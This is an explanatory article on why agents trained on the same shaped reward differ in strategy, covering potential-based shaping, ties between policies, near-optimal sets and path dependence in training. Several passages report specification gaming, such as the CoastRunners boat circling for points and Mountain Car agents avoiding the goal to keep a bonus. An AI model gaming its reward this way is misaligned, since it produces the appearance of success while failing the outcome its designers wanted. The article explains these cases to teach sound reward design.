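# Behavioural diversity of agents trained on the same shaped reward

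## Shaped rewards, proxy scores and what counts as a different strategy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Hard tasks often give a reward only at the end, so designers add rewards for progress along the way, and the result is called a shaped reward. Agents trained separately on the same shaped reward sometimes reach nearly the same score in quite different ways. In other cases they all do the task the same way, even though another way would have scored just as well. Behavioural diversity is how much the agents differ in the way they do the task.

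Agents with the same score can use different strategies, and much practical work depends on knowing which strategy an agent uses. Someone debugging an agent needs to know whether a fault comes from the reward, in which case retraining will probably reproduce it, or from one unlucky training run. Game testers who use agents to look for bugs will miss any bug on a route that none of their agents takes. An agent that must cooperate with unknown partners has to cope with the habits those partners learned, so *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (2026) uses a range of shaped rewards instead of one. If one agent passes a safety check, that is weak evidence that another agent with the same score but a different strategy would pass.

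### Agents, policies and runs

At each time step an agent receives a description of its situation, takes an action, and gets back a number, called the reward, and a new situation. Everything outside the agent is its environment. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, counts whatever the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment. A robot's motors and the computation of its reward are therefore both part of its environment.

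The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which it picks actions from what it observes. An episode is one self-contained attempt, such as one game or one trip through a maze, and the return is the total reward the agent collects in it. Designers often discount later rewards by a factor γ slightly below 1, so that an episode with rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on has the return

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

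With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives on the eighth move adds 0.99⁷, or about 0.93, to the return. The same reward two moves later would add less, so discounting favours policies that finish quickly.

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return from any state. Murphy (2024) points out in *Reinforcement Learning* that one problem can have several optimal policies, which by definition all have the same expected return. So even a perfect training procedure determines only the expected return, not which optimal policy the agent learns.

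A run is one complete execution of a training procedure, and it produces one agent. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) compare the agent to a single laboratory rat and the algorithm, with all its settings fixed, to the subspecies. They attribute the differences between agents to two sources. The neural network's initial weights are random, so agents differ before they have seen any data. Each agent then has different experiences, both because the environment contains chance events and because agents choose different actions. An agent that happens to turn left early on gathers data about what lies to the left and then learns from that data.

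Researchers usually identify a run by its random seed, the number that starts the program's random number generator, but runs with the same seed may produce different agents. *Beyond Model Capacity* (2026), a study of agents that manage an investment portfolio, repeated runs with one seed on one device and got excess returns on test data from −83.1% to +306.7%, a span covering 70% of the range across all 100 seeds in the study. The seed fixed the initial weights exactly but not the order in which the graphics processor did its arithmetic, which affects rounding. The paper suggests, without having measured it, that a rounding difference can push a value across a threshold and change a trade, after which the agent learns from different data. It also notes that nearly identical portfolios can produce very different returns, so different scores do not prove that agents behave differently.

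*From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences* (Govoni, Bartashevich and colleagues, 2026) argues that reporting only the average or the best run hides the range of behaviours that training can produce. Most engineers treat such variation as noise to average out. The average can also be a poor guide to the score a single agent is likely to get. Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 agents with DQN, a standard algorithm, on Mountain Car, a test in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The mean return was about −425, but the most likely return for any one agent was about −450, and some agents got about −250.

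Models with similar scores can also behave very differently. *A Score Is Not a Policy* (2026) examines three training runs of a model that decides when to revise its plan, with final accuracies of 0.467, 0.486 and 0.475. One resulting model followed the same timetable in 99% of episodes, while another spread its revisions over many timetables. The remaining model made only the compulsory opening commitment in 79% of episodes.

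### Paying a robot to fetch things

In *Reward and Diversity in Multirobot Foraging*, Balch trained teams of one to eight simulated robots to carry each coloured object to the bin for its colour. Each robot's policy was a table that listed one of six ready-made behaviours, such as wandering or heading for the red bin, for each combination of nine yes-or-no perceptions, such as whether the gripper holds a red object. The robots began with random tables and improved them by trial and error.

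One of Balch's reward functions rewarded a robot only for making a delivery. This reward is sparse because the robot has to find an object, grasp it, carry it to the right bin and let go before it receives anything. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains why this makes learning difficult. All unsuccessful attempts have the same total reward, so a robot that came within a metre of the bin has no more to learn from than one that spun on the spot. Even after a success, the learning procedure still has to work out which of the robot's many actions contributed to it.

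Balch's shaped reward, adapted from a scheme by the roboticist Maja Matarić, also gives a robot positive reward for picking up an object and for moving towards the bin while holding it. It penalises the robot for dropping the object elsewhere or carrying it away from the bin. Robots trained with this reward settled on stable policies fastest, but they eventually delivered about as many objects as robots rewarded only for their own deliveries.

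If a designer rewarded pick-ups but forgot to penalise drops, an agent could gain reward by picking up and dropping one object over and over. In Murphy's football example, a player given extra reward for touching the ball may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. The best-known real case comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players earn points for hitting targets along the course and not for progress around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but the agent scored on average 20% more than human players. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) classes the points as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. On that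 reading, the learning worked as it should, because circling was the better way to earn points.

The extra reward can be much smaller than the main one and still change which strategy is best. In the central example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), reaching the real goal gives the agent a large reward M but then keeps it in an ordinary state for a very long time. Staying at an intermediate goal gives an average of M/20 per step, which adds up to more over time.

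The return under a shaped reward is thus a proxy score for the outcome the designer wanted, and the two need to be measured separately. Balch judged every team by the number of objects it delivered in a timed trial, whichever reward it had trained on. Sutton and Barto go further and advise rewarding a chess program only for winning, not for capturing pieces, because it might learn to capture pieces and lose the game. Designers still shape rewards because a sparse reward can be too hard to learn from. One method, potential-based shaping, provably leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged.

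### Three things people call diversity

In reinforcement learning, "diversity" can mean randomness in one agent's actions, differences between agents from separate runs, or differences between members of one team. Any one of these can occur without the others.

Randomness is a property of a single policy: in the same situation, a random policy picks different actions with certain probabilities. The usual measure is entropy, −Σ π(a) log π(a), summed over the available actions a, where π(a) is the probability of choosing a. Entropy is zero when the agent always does the same thing and largest when all actions are equally likely. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counts entropy among the most basic measures of behavioural diversity, but adds that more randomness does not guarantee meaningful variety. Training usually doesn't preserve randomness either. In *Using Reward Uncertainty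 to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) note that with a single reward function some deterministic policy is always optimal, and that most standard methods aim to converge to one. Engineers can preserve randomness by adding a bonus for entropy, but the best policy then gives some probability to every action, including very bad ones.

Run-to-run diversity is the difference in behaviour between agents from separate runs. It can be high even when every agent is perfectly predictable. For example, each of ten runs might produce a robot that always searches one part of the field first, with the part differing between robots. If all the agents choose actions with the same probabilities, run-to-run diversity is zero, even if each agent is highly random.

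Balch's results concern team diversity, which is the difference in behaviour between agents that act together in one environment. Teams became most diverse when every robot earned reward for any robot's delivery, and the shaped reward generally produced the least diverse teams. These results don't show whether teams from separate runs would have resembled each other. Training might produce the same division of labour every time, with one robot for red objects and one for blue, which is high team diversity with no run-to-run diversity. Or it might produce teams of identical robots whose shared behaviour changes from run to run. Identical team members are common because current methods tend to favour them, mainly to save computation, as Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024) note in *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*.

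Random noise can make a team of agents look diverse even when they share one policy. *Controlling Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a team whose agents must all act alike given the same observation, so they learn only one policy. They travel as a group from a common starting point and drift slightly apart only because the training procedure adds random noise to their actions to encourage exploration.

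### Seventy equal routes across a grid

Fu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information*, use a small example in which ties are easy to count. An agent starts in the top left cell of a 5 by 5 grid and has to reach the bottom right cell, one cell at a time. The shortest routes take 8 moves, 4 to the right and 4 down, in any order. The number of possible orders is

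8! / (4! × 4!) = 70.

Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 on arrival, with γ = 0.99. Each of the 70 routes then has a return of 0.99⁷, about 0.932. A route with a detour needs at least 10 moves, so its return is at most 0.99⁹, about 0.914. Now suppose shaping adds a small bonus for each move that brings the agent nearer the goal and an equal penalty for each move that takes it further away. Every shortest route consists of eight moves nearer the goal and gets the same eight bonuses at the same time steps, so the 70 deterministic routes still have equal returns.

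An agent that tosses a fair coin wherever both moves are open would eventually use all 70 routes, though not equally often. It would follow the top edge and then the right edge with probability 1/16, and a strict staircase down the middle with probability 1/128. This variety comes from randomness in one agent. If seventy runs produced seventy predictable agents, one for each route, the variety would be run-to-run diversity. Two agents that crossed the grid together, each passing through a different corner, would make a diverse team.

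There are far more policies than routes because a policy specifies a move for every cell, including cells the agent never enters. In 16 of the cells, both "right" and "down" begin a shortest route to the goal, so 2¹⁶ = 65,536 deterministic policies are optimal from every cell. These policies produce only 70 different routes from the start.

There are surely fewer strategies than routes, if a strategy is a recognisable way of doing the task. Fu and colleagues observe that people see two routes near the diagonal as alike and a route along the edge as different. Counting the moves on which two routes differ gives the opposite answer. A staircase that alternates right and down, starting with right, differs at all eight moves from its mirror image, which starts with down. Yet the two routes meet at every second cell and are only a diagonal step apart in between. The route along the top and right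 edges agrees with the right-first staircase on four of its eight moves, but halfway through, agents on these two routes are four moves apart.

Routes across an empty grid are hard to divide into distinct strategies. Replacing the consecutive moves "right, down" with "down, right" changes a route by only one cell, and a chain of such swaps can turn any route into any other. Blocking the centre cell removes 36 of the 70 routes. Of the rest, 17 pass above and to the right of the block and 17 pass below and to the left, and no chain of single swaps connects the two groups. For most purposes, the grid then has two strategies, each with small variations.

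Other purposes need different groupings. If the outer cells were next to a stairwell, a safety engineer would care which routes touch the edge and hardly care which side of the block they pass. Two routes count as one strategy when the difference between them does not matter for the question at hand. Someone has to decide which differences matter before a behavioural distance, a number for how differently two policies behave, is of much use.

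## Working out which strategies a shaped reward leaves tied

A designer can often work out before training which strategies will tie for the best return. In a small task, it is enough to list some strategies, note when each one receives each part of the reward, and add up the discounted amounts. In a large task, nobody can list every strategy, but the same sums still show whether a bonus favours one strategy or gives the agent a higher return for never finishing. For one family of shaped rewards, a theorem gives the answer without these sums.

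### Shaping that cancels out

Potential-based shaping starts from a potential, a function Φ that assigns a number to every state, usually a higher one to states nearer the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the ordinary reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Moving to a state with a higher potential generally earns a bonus, and moving back incurs a penalty of roughly the same size. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) that adding F leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged for any Φ, though a poor choice of Φ may slow learning.

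To see why, write out the discounted shaping terms for an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The opening bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the next one contributes −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The same happens at every later state except the last, and the whole sum collapses, or telescopes, to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

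If every episode ends in a state with potential zero, the shaping terms cancel except for −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the start state. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return from a given start by the same amount. Policies that were tied stay tied, and a policy that was 0.02 worse than the best is still 0.02 worse. Klassen (2016) notes in a set of lecture slides on the proof, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that this shaping also preserves near-optimal policies. Because the terms cancel within each episode, the result doesn't depend on the agent seeing the full state. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) use this in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* to extend the result to agents with a limited view.

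In the same 5 by 5 grid, with a reward of 1 on arrival and γ = 0.99, let Φ be minus the number of moves to the goal, so Φ is −8 at the start and 0 at the goal. The first move of a shortest route takes Φ from −8 to −7 and earns a bonus of 0.99 × (−7) + 8 = 1.07. The next move earns 1.06, and so on down to 1.00 for the last. The discounted bonuses sum to exactly 8 on all 70 shortest routes.

Detours also gain exactly 8 in shaping reward. Suppose the agent steps forward, steps back and then follows a shortest route. It gains 1.07 from the step forward and loses 0.92 from the step back, which leaves it 0.159 ahead after discounting. But the detour also delays the shortest route's shaping rewards, worth 8, by two moves, which lowers their value by 8 × (1 − 0.99²), or 0.159. The only net effect is that the agent arrives later, so arrival is worth 0.914 instead of 0.932.

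Leaving γ out of the formula is an easy mistake, and it can break ties. The formula then rewards the agent for reducing its distance to the goal, as in Safety-Gymnasium's benchmark *Goal* tasks. Suppose the grid's designer does this with straight-line distance while the agent still discounts by 0.99. Earlier reductions are now worth more, which favours routes near the diagonal because they get close to the goal sooner. The 16 routes that return to the diagonal after every second move tie for best, about 0.03 ahead of the route along the top and right edges. That lead is larger than the 0.018 by which a shortest route previously beat a ten-move one. With γ in place, all 70 shortest routes would have gained the same 5.66.

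Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any shaping that isn't potential-based may make a suboptimal policy optimal. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns that this doesn't mean all useful shaping must be potential-based. Other bonuses can be harmless in a particular environment. In the earlier grid example, the fixed bonus and equal penalty aren't potential-based with γ = 0.99, yet the 70 routes stayed tied.

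### The potential at the end of an episode

The leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) can change which policy is best unless Φ is zero wherever an episode ends. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two exits from a state of potential 0. The first exit gives a reward of 100 and has potential 10, while the second gives no reward and has potential 1,000. With γ = 0.99, the shaped return is 100 + 9.9 = 109.9 for the first exit and 990 for the second, so the optimal policy switches from the first to the second.

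Grześ fixes this by treating the potential as zero at whatever state the episode ends in. Dropping the shaping reward for the final move isn't enough, because the states just before the exits can also have unequal potentials.

Grześ applies the same rule when an episode stops because time has run out. Khabibullaev and Dandekar instead kept the ordinary potential at the time limit, which left an error of at most γ³²⁴, or about 0.04, times the largest potential. The error was this small because their episodes lasted up to 324 steps. With a limit of 20 steps, the factor would have been 0.82.

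The potential may also change during training, for example when a program keeps re-estimating it from the agent's experience. According to Bahrpeyma, the terms still cancel if each step uses the old state's potential at the time the agent left it and the new state's potential at the time the agent reached it. Many training programs store past steps and reuse them. If such a program updates only one of the two potentials in a stored step, the terms no longer cancel.

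### Making other bonuses harmless

Designers often want to keep an existing bonus, such as a reward for visiting unfamiliar states, without changing the optimal policies. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, proposed translating any bonus into a changing potential over states and actions. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2022) proved that the translated bonus can alter the optimal policy, contrary to the original paper's claim. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) explain in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* that the method protects the choice of the first action in an episode, but later actions may be wrong under the original reward.

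Behboudian and colleagues shrink the bonus steadily to zero, so that the agent finishes its training on the original reward. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues give the agent the full bonus and subtract it later, adjusted for discounting, either after a fixed delay or at the end of the episode. Their proof covers only episodic tasks with bonuses that don't depend on what the agent does afterwards.

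These methods worked in small test environments. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested them on Montezuma's Revenge, a harder environment in which rewards are very rare, and none did better than the uncorrected bonus. The paper's alternative adjusts a bonus only when it would make a worse action look as good as the best one, or make an optimal action look worse. This method did beat the uncorrected bonus. In theory it keeps all optimal policies tied, which matters to anyone who wants to preserve variety, but it relies on the agent's estimates of how good each action is, and those can be wrong.

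### Bonuses that change which strategies are best

Suppose the designer of the grid adds a bonus of 0.1 that the agent can collect once, by entering the centre cell. There are 6 shortest routes to the centre and 6 from there to the goal, so 36 of the 70 routes earn the bonus and the other 34 are no longer optimal. If the designer moves the bonus to the top right corner, the only optimal route is four moves right and then four down. The same routes would be optimal with a bonus of 0.001, although the others would then fall short by less than 0.001.

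A bonus that the agent can collect repeatedly may do more damage. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they report that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20–50 metres around the starting point. It earned reward on the part of each circle that took it towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

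The same arithmetic applies to the grid. Suppose each move nearer the goal earns 0.03 and each move away carries no penalty. A shortest route is then worth about 1.16, including the reward for arrival. An agent that shuttles forever between the starting cell and its neighbour earns 0.03 on every second move, for a total of about 1.51. All 70 shortest routes still tie, but none is optimal any more.

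Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this kind of bonus on two maze tasks, rewarding agents for every reduction in straight-line distance and never penalising an increase. None of their 20 agents learned either task, and nearly all of the final test episodes contained loops. When they used the same distance in the potential-based formula, 17 of 20 agents learned.

Reaching the goal can lower an agent's total reward if it stops the bonuses. In *BAMDP Shaping* (2024), agents in Mountain Car received extra reward for being far from the bottom of the valley, and eventually learned to avoid the goal so they could keep collecting the bonus. A potential-based version of the bonus removed that incentive but didn't help them learn.

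Some designers limit how often an agent can collect a bonus. *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018) gave agents early rewards near their destination, but only once at each location and only while they were getting closer. This stopped them from repeatedly collecting rewards around the goal. Agents could still collect slightly more reward on a longer path than on a shorter one, so the paper reports only the rewards they received at the destination.

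### Ties between parts of a reward

Many shaped rewards add up points for several kinds of event, so different mixtures of events can give the same total. Suppose a foraging robot gets 1 point for each pickup and 3 for each delivery. With 9 pickups and 7 deliveries, it scores 9 + 21 = 30. A robot that picks objects up and drops them 30 times, without delivering any, also scores 30. Six mixtures in between give the same score, such as 18 pickups with 4 deliveries. Someone who sees only the total can't tell whether the robot delivered anything, so it helps to record each component separately.

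Two strategies with equal scores may both be suboptimal, because the robot might be able to score more by doing something else in the same time. Suppose an episode lasts 120 seconds, picking up an object and dropping it on the spot takes 4 seconds, and picking up an object and delivering it takes 16. Both activities earn one point every 4 seconds, so the eight combinations that fill the episode exactly tie for best with 30 points. If a delivery took 15 seconds, the robot could deliver 8 objects and score 32. If a delivery took 17 seconds, 7 deliveries would score only 28 and leave no time for extra pickups, so dropping every object on the spot would be best, with 30.

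A faster gripper or a more distant bin can therefore change the best strategy even if the reward stays the same. Before training, it helps to estimate how many points per second the agent could earn from each behaviour it could repeat. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a similar danger for a bicycle that earns reward for staying upright. If turning towards the goal risks a fall, the best strategy may be to ride in circles and collect the balance reward.

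The pickup reward can be made safe by basing it on a potential that is 1 while the robot holds an object and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.99, the robot then earns 0.99 for a pickup, loses 0.01 for each further step it holds the object, and loses 1 when it lets go, whether at the bin or elsewhere. After discounting, these amounts cancel over the episode, so only deliveries affect which policy is best.

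### Strategies that nearly tie

Exact ties depend on particular reward values. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites a proof that a reward function drawn at random from a continuous distribution has zero probability of having two optimal policies that differ in how often they visit each state. But it also notes that many reward functions may have near ties, with several near-optimal patterns of visits.

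Let V^π be the expected return of policy π from the start and V* the best possible. For a tolerance ε, the near-optimal set is

Π_ε = {π : V^π ≥ V* − ε}.

When the tolerance ε is 0, the set contains only policies that achieve the best return from the start state, and raising ε can only add policies. On the unshaped grid, a tolerance of 0.01 admits only the 70 shortest routes. A tolerance of 0.02 also admits routes of ten moves. A deterministic agent can use only the 224 of these that never visit a cell twice, because on returning to a cell it would repeat its earlier move and loop forever. That makes 294 routes in all, and a tolerance of 0.04 also admits routes of twelve moves.

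Most of the extra routes are just a shortest route with a small detour, but in other tasks a slightly larger ε adds a completely different strategy. When a delivery takes 17 seconds, the best foraging robot delivers nothing and scores 30, but with ε = 2 the set also includes the robot that delivers 7 objects. A designer who wants to know what training might produce should set ε to at least the smallest difference in return that training can reliably distinguish.

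This definition depends only on the return from the start. *Strong Polynomiality of the Value Iteration Algorithm for Computing Nearly Optimal Policies* (2020) uses a stricter one, in which a policy must come within ε of the best return from every state. The difference matters for agents that end up in unusual states. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that a policy within ε of the best at the start may fall further short later on.

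A small tolerance for each decision can also allow a large loss over the whole episode. *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2020) studies policies that offer a clinician several acceptable actions instead of one. It proves that if every action offered is within ε of the best in its state, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ), which is 100ε when γ = 0.99. On the grid, even moving away from the goal when next to it reduces the return by only 0.0199, so a tolerance of 0.02 per move allows every move in every cell, and an agent could wander forever and earn nothing.

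In larger tasks it may be possible to sample near-optimal policies instead of counting them. Alami Chehboune, Llorente and colleagues (2022), in *CAMEO*, made random changes to the weights of a small policy network and favoured changes that led to high returns or to behaviour that a second network failed to predict. They collected 100 policies for each of two tasks, a gridworld and a walk beside a cliff. The policies mostly took the shortest paths but also took some longer ones. *CAMEO* calls all the policies optimal, but the agent loses a point for every step in these tasks, so the longer paths are at best near-optimal.

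### What the reward cannot settle

An agent that crosses the grid by a staircase through the centre is optimal under the plain reward for arrival, any potential-based version of that reward, and the version with a bonus at the centre. Observing an agent may therefore not reveal which reward it trained on, and agents with equal scores may have different aims. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, examine this problem for methods that infer a reward from behaviour. They call a reward partially identifiable when several reward functions fit the same policy. Knowing the reward may not be enough to predict the behaviour either, since 70 different routes are optimal under the plain reward on the grid and it gives no reason to expect one over another.

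Which of the tied strategies an agent learns depends on the training process, and potential-based shaping can change that process without changing which strategies are tied. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for some standard algorithms, this kind of shaping has the same effect as starting the agent with different estimates of how good each action is.

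Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured how large the effect of shaping can be. In one of their tasks, the agent has to find the only gap in a line of lava, and touching the lava ends the episode. They trained ten agents on the plain reward, ten with a potential based on straight-line distance, and ten with a potential based on the shortest walkable path. Apart from the small error at the time limit, all three rewards rank policies identically. Yet one agent failed to learn with the plain reward, three with straight-line distance, and none with walkable distance. Early in training, agents with straight-line distance died in 53% of episodes, compared with 23% for those with the plain reward.

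The zero potential at the end of an episode helps to explain the deaths. The potentials in this experiment were negative, so any step that ended the episode raised the potential to zero and gave the agent a bonus. Halfway to the goal, stepping into lava gave about 0.5 in shaping reward, while the best step forward gave about 0.12. Dying and reaching the goal bring the same total shaping reward over a whole episode, so walking into lava is never optimal, but an agent early in training responds to the immediate bonus.

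Training can also fail to produce any of the optimal strategies. In a task with a wall instead of lava and a narrower field of view, three of the ten agents with the walkable-distance potential never learned the task and went round in loops until time ran out, while all ten agents with the plain reward learned it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the cause was the small bonus their potential gave at every step, even for standing still. They shifted the potential to turn that bonus into a penalty, but two of ten new agents still failed, and the cause remains unknown.

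## How training settles on one of the available strategies

Training usually produces an agent that does the task in a single way, even when many ways would earn the same reward. The random initial weights make the agent slightly more likely to take some actions than others, which affects the data it gathers first. Training then strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward in that data, and exploration falls until the agent rarely tries anything else.

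### From a slight preference to a fixed habit

On the 5 by 5 grid, one seed might give a 52% chance that an untrained agent's first move is to the right, and another seed 47%. This difference hardly matters in the first episode, but it makes the agent's first success slightly more likely to come from one side of the grid. Govoni and colleagues describe how small disturbances early in training can push an agent into lasting individual biases. This is called path dependence, meaning that the final behaviour depends on the order of events in training as well as on the task and the reward.

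Practice widens the gap in performance between two strategies, even when they would be equally good once mastered. Suppose a foraging robot could learn to deliver 8 objects by searching either the left or the right half of the field. If it happened to practise mostly on the left, it may so far manage 6 deliveries there and 2 on the right. Learning then pushes it further to the left, because that half currently gives the better score. The robot would have to accept a worse score for a while to find out that the right half is just as good.

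Whether the agent finds another strategy depends on how it explores. A common method, ε-greedy exploration, takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action that currently looks best. Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022) point out in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* that this mostly collects data near the current best policy. If another strategy begins with four particular moves that the agent doesn't currently favour, and each state offers four actions, the agent makes those moves in a row with probability (ε/4)⁴. That is once in 256 attempts when ε = 1, and once in 2.56 million when ε = 0.1. Designers often lower ε during training, so a strategy the agent missed early becomes much harder to find later.

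An agent can still leave a poor policy without ever stumbling on the best one. Dann and colleagues note that it only has to find a better policy near its current one, and a series of such improvements can take it a long way. That helps an agent out of a bad strategy if there is a path of steadily better policies leading away from it. It doesn't help an agent move between two tied strategies, because a policy at the top has nothing better nearby. (Their guarantees assume a fixed exploration rule, and they leave a falling ε to future work.)

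Policy gradient methods, which directly adjust the probability of each action to raise the expected return, often narrow the agent's choices without any schedule. As one action becomes more probable, the agent samples the others less. The narrowing can be uneven. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and other tasks. During training, the typical probability of each word fragment in the model's final answers rose from about 78% to 94%, while in its reasoning it fell slightly, from about 53% to 50%. The mixture of tasks changed during the run, which may account for part of this. A model can also vary its wording without varying its strategy, so these figures cannot show whether the model had settled on one way of solving a problem.

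### How chance breaks an exact tie

A very simple learner is enough to show what happens when two strategies are exactly as good as each other. Suppose it uses strategy A with probability p and strategy B otherwise, and both always earn a reward of 1. After each episode it moves the probability of the strategy it just used a fraction α of the way towards 1:

- after A, p becomes p + α(1 − p)
- after B, p becomes p − αp.

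The expected change in p is

p × α(1 − p) − (1 − p) × αp = 0.

The reward pushes p in neither direction on average, but every episode moves it up or down, and the steps shrink only as p approaches 0 or 1, so the learner eventually settles on one strategy. The product p(1 − p) measures how far the learner is from settling, and its average over many runs is multiplied by 1 − α² each episode. With α = 0.1 and a start at p = 0.5, that average falls from 0.25 to about 0.09 after 100 episodes and to less than 0.002 after 500.

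The average of p over all runs never changes during training, so the share of runs that end on A equals the starting probability of A. If every run starts at 0.6, for example, 60% end on A. Each agent chooses randomly between the strategies at the start but always uses the same one by the end, so the remaining variation is between runs.

Many real algorithms reinforce an action only when it does better than expected. If both strategies earned exactly the same reward and the expectations were accurate, such an algorithm would leave p unchanged, and the agent could go on mixing the two. In practice the expectations are imperfect estimates, and the agent is rarely equally practised at both strategies, so it usually drifts towards one of them.

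### Basins of attraction

Runs split evenly between strategies only if the strategies are about equally easy to reach. A strategy's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which training ends at that strategy. Two strategies with identical returns can have basins of very different sizes. When training is noisy, the same starting point can lead to different strategies, so it makes more sense to ask how probable each one is.

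In the earlier grid with its centre blocked, 17 shortest routes passed on each side. If the designer instead blocks the cell diagonally inside the top right corner, 54 shortest routes remain. Only one passes above and to the right of the block, following the top and right edges, while the other 53 pass on the other side. All 54 have the same return.

Suppose an untrained agent tosses a fair coin whenever both forward moves are open, and training makes the first route the agent completes permanent. To pass the block on the corner side, the agent has to toss "right" three times in a row, after which the block leaves it no other forward move. About one run in eight would learn the corner route. On an 11 by 11 grid with the block in the matching place, it would take nine "right" tosses in a row, so one run in 512 would learn that route. Someone who trained twenty agents on the larger grid would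 probably see all twenty pass on the same side and might conclude that the reward required it.

For the small grid, counting routes would have given 1 in 54 instead of 1 in 8. The size of a basin depends on how often agents start in it and on how the algorithm then moves them, so the number of optimal policies of each kind doesn't determine it.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) studies how many settings of a neural network's weights produce roughly the same policy, using a quantity called the local learning coefficient. Roughly, the coefficient is low when many nearby settings of the weights do almost equally well, which tends to go with simpler policies. The paper proves that for an idealised learner, which spreads its belief over many policies, the coefficient governs where that belief concentrates. It predicts that real training will move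 in stages from simple policies that fall well short of the best return to complex ones that come closer to it. Agents in a gridworld developed this way, with sharp drops in the shortfall as the coefficient rose. If the theory also applies to strategies with the same return, training should tend to find the simpler one. That would make separate runs more alike, but one gridworld is thin evidence for such a general rule.

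### Shaping as a different starting point

Wiewiora's 2003 result, that potential-based shaping acts like a change in an agent's initial estimates, applies to tabular learners, which store a separate number for each combination of state and action. Q-learning, for example, keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s. After each move it adds α times the error

δ = r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a),

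where r is the reward, s′ is the new state and the maximum is over the actions available there.

Take two such learners. One trains on the shaped reward and starts with a table of zeros. The other trains on the plain reward, but every entry for state s starts at Φ(s). The second learner's entries are thus higher by Φ(s) at the outset. If both now make the same move, the first learner's error is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a),

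and the second learner's error is

r + γ[max Q(s′, ·) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)].

Suppose one Q-learner receives potential-based shaping rewards, and another receives no shaping but starts with the first learner's initial Q-values plus the potential Φ(s). Given the same experience, both tables change by the same amount, so the gap between them stays at Φ(s). The gap is the same for every action in a state, so the two learners prefer the same actions by the same margins. If they choose actions by comparing estimates, as in ε-greedy exploration, and draw the same random numbers, they behave identically throughout training. The potential has to be zero where an episode ends, because Q-learning fixes the value of that state at zero.

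*Reward Shaping with Dynamic Trajectory Aggregation* (Okudo and Yamada, 2021) concludes from this equivalence that the ideal potential is the best achievable return from each state, which nobody knows before training. Other potentials can leave the optimal set unchanged and still guide the agent badly. Suppose the grid's designer sets Φ = 1 everywhere except at the goal. The equivalent agent trained on the plain reward starts with every estimate at 1, which is too high for nearly every move. Each time it tries an action without reaching the goal, that action's estimate drops slightly, so it moves on to actions it hasn't tried. With Φ = −1, every estimate starts too low. As soon as the agent tries one action, that action looks better than the rest, even if it was to bump into a wall. The agent may keep bumping into the wall until random exploration makes it try something else. The first potential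 subtracts 0.01 from the reward for each ordinary step, and the second adds 0.01.

A potential can also change when the agent commits to a strategy. With the plain reward and a table of zeros, no estimate changes until the agent first reaches the goal, so its early preferences depend on the route it happened to take there. If Φ is minus the distance to the goal, the first forward move from the starting cell already earns 1.07 in shaping reward. Whichever of "right" and "down" the agent tries first then has the higher estimate, long before the agent has seen the goal.

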